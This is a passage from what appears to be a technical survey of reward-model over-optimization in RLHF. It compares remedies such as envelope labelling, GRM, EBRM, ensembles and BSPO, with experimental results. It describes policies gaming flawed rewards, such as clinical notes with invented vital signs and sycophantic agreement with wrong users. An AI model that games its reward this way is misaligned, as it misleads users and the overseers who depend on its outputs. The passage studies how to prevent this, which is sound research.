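The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain. The 95% intervals for the rate of invented vital signs are 4.7% to 42.2% after base-model labelling and 0% to 4.2% after envelope labelling. One seed accounts for 26 of the 38 bad notes in the base-model condition. After 32 updates, the rate was 0.5% in both conditions, so the difference appeared only under stronger optimization.

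The published rubrics from one seed show how the labels may have mattered. The rubric based on the base model's notes also warns against inventing vital signs. But it gives 0 points to a note with no vital signs, while an unsupported claim usually caps that element's score at 1 out of 2, so a policy could still gain by inventing measurements. The rubric based on envelope samples removes this gain by giving 0 points for any fabricated set of numbers.

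An earlier version of the experiment, with different models and a single seed, gave similar results. Of the 1,600 notes in each condition, 17.4% had three or more invented vital signs after base-model labelling, compared with 0.2% after envelope labelling.

The benefit may come mainly from labelling the output of an optimized policy and less from the envelope's weighting. When the researchers labelled plain samples from a policy optimized against the original auditor, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, compared with 4 with envelope samples and 29 with base-model samples. The envelope method had accepted most of the optimized policy's notes, so 17 of the 24 notes chosen for labelling were the same under both methods. In this task, one round of the older practice of labelling fresh policy samples worked at least as well as the envelope method.

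The second experiment was a controlled test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A language model chose between a correct answer and a wrong one that the user had suggested, and the researchers instructed the judge to reward agreement. Instead of training a policy, they calculated the optimal KL-penalized policy exactly, with a penalty of 0.25 in the notation used here. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the true score.

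The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimization against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. The results then depended on where the labels came from:

| Source of labels | Error after 256 draws | Draws needed to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Optimized policy | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

The envelope produced the overrated wrong answers half of the time, which the base model rarely did.

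The envelope's advantage over the optimized policy was larger in a simulation of the earlier example with four responses overrated by different amounts. 64 labels from the envelope reduced regret from about 4.0 to below 0.2, while labels from the optimized policy left it above 3.4.

Sampling from the envelope can take a lot of compute. The clinical experiment drew notes from the optimized policy with a target acceptance rate of 80%, which takes little compute but keeps the samples close to that policy. In the simulation, the same approach would have needed about 13 million proposals for each accepted sample. Dandapanthula and colleagues also describe training a model to sample from the envelope directly, but they have tested this only where they could list every response, not on language models that write free text.

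We also can't assume that a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn as much from so few labels. An editor can turn eight notes into a written rule that applies to all future notes, but eight new comparisons would change a reward model's weights, and the effect on other responses would depend on their features. The errors also have different causes. The auditor's rubric explicitly rewarded documented vital signs, whereas a contrastively trained reward model may overrate a response simply because no comparison constrained its score.

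### Comparisons that keep the loss fixed

Testing whether the negatives cause an improvement requires comparisons that keep the loss the same. Several of these experiments include such a comparison, but most also change something besides the negatives.

| Comparison | Loss | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: original pairs, with or without mixed pairs | Same pairwise ranking loss | 3.4 times as many training pairs, including ties |
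| Hong and colleagues: three strong negatives, with or without weak ones | Same softmax loss | More terms in the softmax |
| Bukharin and colleagues: original pairs, with or without searched pairs | Same Bradley–Terry loss | New preferred responses as well as new negatives |
| Bukharin and colleagues: off-topic or searched pairs | Same Bradley–Terry loss | Many more off-topic pairs than searched ones |
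| Dandapanthula and colleagues: labels from the base model or the envelope | No contrastive reward loss | None by design |

Liu and colleagues' result would be more convincing with a control that added the same number of ordinary comparisons, because Gao and colleagues found that more data alone reduces over-optimization. Hong and colleagues compare DPO with a loss that uses one strong and two weak negatives. Both are softmax losses, but theirs has four terms and DPO's has two. They report that adding weak negatives to DPO also helped, but less than in their own loss.

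The best evidence on contrastively trained reward models is Bukharin and colleagues' comparison of off-topic and searched pairs. The smaller set of negatives worked better, so the improvement can't come from the amount of added data. Dandapanthula and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment, with the same judge, editor, policy training and number of labels in both conditions, but they tested where labels should go, not how a preference loss uses them.

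Iterated collection is harder to interpret. Each round normally adds comparisons and trains the policy further, so an improvement between rounds could come from the larger dataset as well as from the new kinds of responses in it. One possible control is to collect the same number of new comparisons on responses from the original policy.

### Unfamiliar responses that are good

Developers who label unfamiliar responses as negatives without checking them may teach the reward model to punish improvements.

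Off-topic responses mostly avoid this problem. They are worse because they don't answer the prompt, so ranking them lower doesn't require assuming that novelty is bad. Liu and colleagues' method ranks a rejected response above every response to another prompt, which can still be wrong. Their training data includes safety comparisons, in which the rejected response may be dangerous, and a polite refusal written for a different prompt could easily be the better answer. These cases can't have done much damage overall, because accuracy on safety questions rose by more than five points. But off-topic negatives provide little evidence about whether a novel response that does answer the prompt is good or bad.

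The objection is more serious for responses found by search. Bukharin and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution responses are likely to be poor because they differ from the expert responses in the training data. This argument would apply equally to gibberish and to an unusually good answer. But their method adds a safeguard by favouring responses that a second reward model scores very low.

The safeguard is essential. In the gold-reward simulation, 93% of the responses the search found on training prompts were both overrated and very poor by the gold score. That share was only 16% when the search weighted the two reward models equally, looking for disagreement without specially emphasizing a low second score. Treating every response that causes strong disagreement as a negative would therefore have produced many questionable labels.

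The human judgements described earlier provide some support for the full method, since people confirmed most of the failures it found. The responses in the remaining cases weren't necessarily good, because the annotators could also call a pair equal. But the annotators checked different pairs from those used to retrain the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

The second reward model can also be wrong. Suppose it wasn't trained on any very short proofs and gives one a low score, while the target model correctly gives it a high score. The search would flag the proof as overrated, and retraining would train the target model to make the second model's mistake. Bukharin and colleagues didn't measure whether retraining lowers the scores of good but unfamiliar responses. The highest gold score rose slightly, which suggests that retraining did little harm among the responses their policy reached, but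 this isn't evidence about better responses that the policy never found.

Fresh samples and envelope samples address the objection directly, because a judge decides which way the score should move. With envelope samples, the judge can also label good responses that an optimized policy has stopped producing. This protection depends on the judge, which in the clinical experiment was another language model. Dandapanthula and colleagues caution against treating its scores as proof of clinical accuracy. Language-model judges can also miss failures that people notice, as Llama 405B did with one of the searched reward models.

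Developers could combine search with human judgement. Bukharin and colleagues mention a 2016 proposal to search for responses on which reward models and human annotators disagree, but consider it too expensive. Their own method needs only about 1,000 pairs per round, though, a small number compared with the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data. If people checked those pairs before retraining, developers could discard the doubtful ones and label any response that turned out to be better as preferred.

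## Experiments that change the loss or penalize unfamiliar responses

Collecting new labels requires money and judgement, so researchers have also looked for remedies that use only the existing comparisons. Some change how the reward model extrapolates to unfamiliar responses, while others keep its scores unchanged and limit how much a policy can gain from them.

### Keeping the language-model head

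A reward model's scalar head starts with random weights. Early training sends gradients through them, which can damage the hidden vectors that pretraining shaped. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this with the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). It keeps the original language-model head next to the scalar head, and both heads read the same hidden vectors. Training minimizes

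(1 − α) · L_BT + α · L_text, where L_text = −log σ(0.1 · log π_LM(y_w|x)).

L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, π_LM(y_w|x) is the probability that the language-model head gives the preferred response, and α is 0.01. When z is far below zero, as the log-probability of a long response is, −log σ(z) is almost exactly −z. L_text is therefore close to a tenth of the ordinary language-modelling loss, and multiplying by α gives that loss an effective weight of about 0.001.

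The table shows how often reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter model and trained on Unified-Feedback chose the preferred response. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench column uses human preferences between answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen hidden vectors | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
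| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Average of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Average of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training improved accuracy on familiar data but left the model less accurate on HHH-Alignment than one whose hidden vectors never changed. This fits the idea that training damages useful features. GRM's gains were also larger on HHH-Alignment (6.4 to 8.4 points) than on familiar data (1.1 to 2.9 points).

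Yang and colleagues also ran a gold-reward simulation with 20,000 comparisons. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose among up to 405 responses, the average gold score rose by about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with ordinary training. During PPO without a KL penalty, the gold score fell early with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with GRM.

In a later experiment, Dai and colleagues used the same kind of text-generation loss to train the reward models for their own method and for the methods they compared it with. Ordinary PPO still over-optimized these reward models. The two experiments used different models, data and amounts of training, so they don't contradict each other, but preserving the hidden vectors isn't always enough to prevent over-optimization.

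### The term that GRM leaves out

The derivation behind GRM starts from a loss that would have acted on unseen responses. Yang and colleagues consider training the reward model against an adversary, a policy that tries to get the highest possible KL-penalized reward:

minimize L_BT + γ · max over π of J(π).

The maximum of J is β log Z, as shown earlier. Its derivative with respect to the score of any response y is π*(y|x), the probability of y under the optimal policy. Training would therefore lower every response's score in proportion to this probability, including responses no one had compared. In the earlier example where response C scores 6, the optimal policy generates C 67% of the time, so C would receive 67% of the downward push. This push is the negative phase of exact likelihood training, and the preference gradient lacks it.

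By itself, the new term could fall forever if training lowered all scores together. An assumption that centres the scores of preferred responses at zero prevents this by adding −γ r(x, y_w), and the loss becomes

L_BT − γ r(x, y_w) + γβ log Z(x).

The last two terms equal −γβ log π*(y_w|x), apart from a constant. Minimizing them raises the preferred response's probability under the optimal policy, which penalizes every unseen response, as the fully normalized loss discussed earlier does.

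Computing Z takes too much computation, so Yang and colleagues don't train with this loss. They replace π* with the separate language-model head, which only has to normalize over possible next tokens. This normalizes the head's probabilities but leaves the rewards unnormalized. GRM can change C's score only through the shared hidden vectors, and the loss doesn't determine whether that score goes up or down.

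A contrastive loss on the hidden vectors has the same limitation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning*, add an unsupervised loss of this kind to the usual ranking loss. They report better generalization and more stable reinforcement learning. A typical loss on representations has the form

−log [ exp(s(e, e⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(e, eⱼ)/τ) ],

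where s measures similarity, e⁺ is another version of the same item, the eⱼ include e⁺ and the vectors of other items, and τ sets the sharpness. The "negatives" here are vectors that training pushes away from e, not responses whose scores it lowers. Such a loss can help a reward model tell two responses apart, but it doesn't indicate which one is better.

### Bounded and centred scores

Centring the scores for each prompt doesn't affect the optimal policy, but limiting the gaps between scores does.

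Label smoothing limits the gaps on training pairs. With d as the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d).

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the gap d between the preferred and rejected scores is ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so training no longer keeps widening the gap. In the earlier length example, the weight would stop at 2.20, but the response of length 10 would still score 15.4 above the best training response. This is because label smoothing limits the slope but not how far the model extrapolates along it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, label smoothing gave no consistent improvement. With 400,000 pairs, its accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 72.1%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

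They also tried adding −γ log σ(r(x, y_w)) to the Bradley–Terry loss to raise the scores of preferred responses above zero. This keeps the centring part of the adversarial loss but drops log Z. It helped slightly with 400,000 pairs and not at all with 40,000. Without log Z, the added term only pushes scores up, so we wouldn't expect it to correct overrated responses.

A developer could instead cap the scores during policy optimization. If the cap is 2, C's score falls from 6 to 2. At β = 1, this reduces C's share of the optimal policy from 67% to 3.6%. At β = 0.1, however, C's share is still 99.4%. The cap limits the error in C's score but leaves it 0.9 higher than A's, and a weak KL penalty magnifies that gap.

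Another method, constrained PPO (2023), holds the policy's average reward near a chosen threshold. Dai and colleagues tested it with a threshold based on earlier runs, in which they could see where the gold score began to fall. The proxy score stayed near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Policies with the same average proxy score can evidently differ in quality.

### An energy over reward values

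Lochab and Zhang leave the trained reward model as it is and adjust its scores afterwards. Their Energy-Based Reward Model (EBRM) adds a small network f(e, r) that takes a response's hidden vector e and a candidate reward r. The network defines

p(r|e) = exp(f(e, r)) / Z(e).

The energy here is −f, and the partition function Z(e) covers possible reward values, not possible responses.

Training needs no new labels. Lochab and Zhang first score all the responses in the preference data with the base reward model. They discard the pairs that it ranks incorrectly, about a quarter of the data. For each remaining response with base score s, they then:

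- create a positive, r₀, by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 to s;
- draw 768 negatives, r₁ to r₇₆₈, from a normal distribution q with mean s and standard deviation 3.5;
- train f to pick out the positive, using the loss −log [ w(r₀) / Σₘ w(rₘ) ], where w(r) = exp(f(e, r))/q(r) and the sum includes r₀.

To score a new response, EBRM searches for the r with the highest f, using up to 50 steps of gradient ascent. The search starts at the base score if that lies in [−2, 2], and otherwise at a random point in this range.

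It is not obvious why this should improve anything. The base score s = φᵀe is a fixed function of the hidden vector, and the positives are centred on s, so a perfectly trained f would peak at s and a successful search would return s unchanged. Any improvement must come from the small network's errors in reproducing the base scores, from the discarded pairs, or from the search.

The scores did improve on benchmarks. On the Reward Model Benchmark (RMB), which combines pairwise tests with tests of picking the best response from a list, the average rose from 42.66% to 45.98%. The base model had only 44 million parameters and was close to guessing on several of the pairwise tests:

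| Pairwise test | Base model | EBRM |
|---|---|---|
| RMB, harmlessness | 52.1% | 58.1% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| RewardBench, chat | 81.0% | 78.2% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 31.0% | 35.5% |
| RewardBench, safety | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 67.5% | 68.5% |

With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the RMB average rose only from 66.69% to 66.86%.

### Does EBRM just limit extreme scores?

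A simple cap can't explain these gains, because capping never reverses the order of two scores. A cap also wouldn't fit Lochab and Zhang's published examples. For a prompt requesting a speech on why one gender is superior, the base model scored a polite refusal at 7.10 and the requested speech at 10.59. EBRM changed these scores to 6.46 and 0.49. The refusal stayed well above 2, so the method doesn't force every score into the starting range.

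The random restart is a more likely explanation. The base scores have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31, so if they are roughly normal, about 40% of responses fall outside [−2, 2] and get a random start. The speech's search began at least 8.6 below its base score, and only about five of 768 training negatives would be that far below. The network has learned little about such distant values, so the search may stall there. In another example, the preferred and rejected responses had almost equal base scores, 8.65 and 8.73, but ended at 7.22 and 2.60. The network may have detected a difference in quality, or the two searches may have started from different random points.

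If stalled searches only added noise to the ranking, accuracy would move towards 50%. That happened on three of the four RewardBench categories, including chat, where accuracy fell. But noise can't explain the rise from 52.1% to 58.1% on harmlessness. A stalled search could help there if very high base scores are often mistakes, since it would lower them and leave more moderate scores unchanged. The ablations vary the width of the negatives, the noise in the positives and the filtering of the data, so they don't separate the effect of the restart from that of the learned energy. Always starting the search from the base score would test this directly.

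Lochab and Zhang trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 PPO steps with different KL penalties. With EBRM, the policy reached higher gold scores than with the base reward model, and over-optimization was delayed but not prevented. The advantage was smaller with a KL penalty of 0.1. These results are evidence that the adjusted scores are harder to exploit, but they don't show that EBRM has learned how good novel responses are, because its positives and negatives are reward values for responses already in the training data. For response C, both the base score and the adjustment are extrapolations.

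### Ensembles

An ensemble uses several reward models and lowers the reward of responses on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five models on the same comparisons, with different random heads and data orders, and combined their scores r₁ to r₅ in three ways:

- **Mean:** the average of the five scores
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the five scores
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores

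Suppose all five models score A at 1.10 and B at 0, but give C scores of 6, 5, 1, 0 and −2. C's mean score is 2, so C still ranks first by the mean. Its worst-case score is −2. Its variance is 9.2, so its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 2 − 0.5 × 9.2 = −2.6. Both conservative methods therefore rank C last.

In the gold-reward simulation, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles showed no over-optimization under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws. These two and the mean ensemble all improved the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with 25% of the labels wrong, but the mean ensemble still over-optimized with wrong labels. With PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles reduced over-optimization but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it, compared with 0.2 for a single reward model.

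Lochab and Zhang used almost the same set-up as Coste and colleagues but got a different ranking. In their PPO runs, averaging the reward models' scores worked better than either conservative ensemble method. They used three reward models and a variance weight of 0.1, whereas Coste and colleagues used five models and preferred a weight of 0.5 for best-of-n. The benefit of penalizing disagreement may therefore depend on details of the ensemble.

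Ensembles leave the scores of unseen responses unconstrained and use disagreement between members to guess which scores to distrust. This can catch errors from random initialization, because those errors differ between members. But models trained on the same pairs also learn the same trends. In the length example, every member could learn the reward 2L and give a response of length 10 a score of 20, so every version of the ensemble would also give it 20. Dai and colleagues raise this objection and cite *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023).

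### Penalizing tokens outside the reward data

Dai and colleagues propose Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). It estimates which responses resemble the reward model's training data and trains the policy to avoid the rest, without relying on disagreement among reward models.

The estimate is the same token-by-token test of support used to measure the proxy's accuracy. Let s be the prompt and the response so far, and let b(a|s) be the probability that token a comes next in the reward data. The reward model learns b through its language-model head, using a next-token loss that is added to the Bradley–Terry loss with a weight of 0.01. A token counts as unsupported if b(a|s) is below a threshold close to zero.

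BSPO then changes the value function, Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward after token a. The training target for Q(s, a) is

- r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if a is supported, where s′ includes the new token, a′ is the policy's next token and γ is a discount factor;
- Q_min if a is unsupported, where Q_min is at or below every possible value.

As soon as the policy chooses an unsupported token, it receives a minimum reward (−15 in the experiments) as a penalty instead of the predicted reward. This discourages overrated responses, even if the reward model would have given the finished text a very high score.

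Dai and colleagues prove that repeated updates with these targets lead to a unique value function. They also prove that policies that always choose the highest-value token use only supported tokens and improve at every step until they reach the best supported policy. For these policies, supported tokens have the same values as under ordinary training.

"Best" here means the highest learned reward, not the highest true reward. If the reward model mistakenly gives a supported response the highest reward, the proof guarantees progress towards that response. The proof also assumes exact values and exact policy improvement, while the experiments used PPO with learned estimates.

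Token-level support is also an imperfect test for familiarity, because a response can consist entirely of plausible next tokens and still, as a whole, be unlike anything in the data, for example because it is far too long. In practice, this didn't seem to happen much with BSPO. Its responses stayed at a moderate length without an explicit length penalty, while those from ordinary PPO and the uncertainty-weighted ensemble were near the maximum length.

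In the gold-reward simulation, BSPO's gold score kept rising with all three reward models (774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters), while most alternatives over-optimized. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low with BSPO but rose sharply with the methods that over-optimized. BSPO also kept improving at larger KL divergences than policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty did. It worked well with thresholds between 0.000001 and 0.0001, but improved more slowly at 0.001 and 0.0000001.

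Dai and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback preferences, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting model:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The published win rates appear to be based on about 250 prompts, which would give each a standard error of roughly 3 points. If so, PPO's decline could be noise, but BSPO's advantage over PPO at 158 steps probably isn't.

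### The cost of pessimism

All these penalties can also suppress good responses. The table compares them using A and B again, with scores of 1.10 and 0, plus a novel response that the reference policy writes 1% of the time, and β = 1. In the first case, the novel response deserves its score of 3. In the second, it deserves 0 but a reward model gives it 6. For the ensemble with independent errors, the members are assumed to agree on A and B, and their errors on the novel response average zero with a standard deviation of 2. In the second case, one member gives the score of 6 and the other four make errors of this usual size. The table uses the average of the members' lowest score in each case.

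| Method | Share of the good response | Share of the bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 9.2% | 67.0% |
| KL penalty doubled to β = 2 | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| Scores capped at 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Lowest of five scores, independent errors | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Lowest of five scores, all members agree | 9.2% | 67.0% |
| Support penalty, some tokens unsupported | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Support penalty, all tokens supported | 9.2% | 67.0% |

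The ensemble with independent errors is the only method that strongly suppresses the bad response while leaving the good one ten times as common as the bad one, but it still removes about 90% of the good response's share. The support penalty is the most severe method for unfamiliar text, where it ignores the score, and the mildest for familiar text, where it leaves the score unchanged. A stronger KL penalty also restrains the policy on familiar responses. In the good-response case, it lowers A's share from 68% to 62%, although A's score was never in doubt.

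Some of these drawbacks appear in the experiments. In Lochab and Zhang's tests, the worst-case ensemble raised pairwise accuracy on harmlessness from 52.1% to 53.5% but lowered it on helpfulness from 48.6% to 45.4%. Dai and colleagues found that the worst-case ensemble led to shorter responses, which they attribute to its conservatism. Neither result separately measures the harm to good novel responses, so the size of that harm remains unknown.

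The methods also differ in how much computation they need. An ensemble of three reward models took 65 seconds to score the RewardBench test set, compared with 22 seconds for one model and 43 for EBRM. GRM requires only one reward model, and BSPO adds little computation to PPO because the reward model also estimates support.

BSPO also has a problem when the prompt itself is unfamiliar. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward data may then contain no suitable response. In that case, the support penalty would discourage every good answer as well as the bad ones, and the policy would need new comparisons to learn which to prefer.
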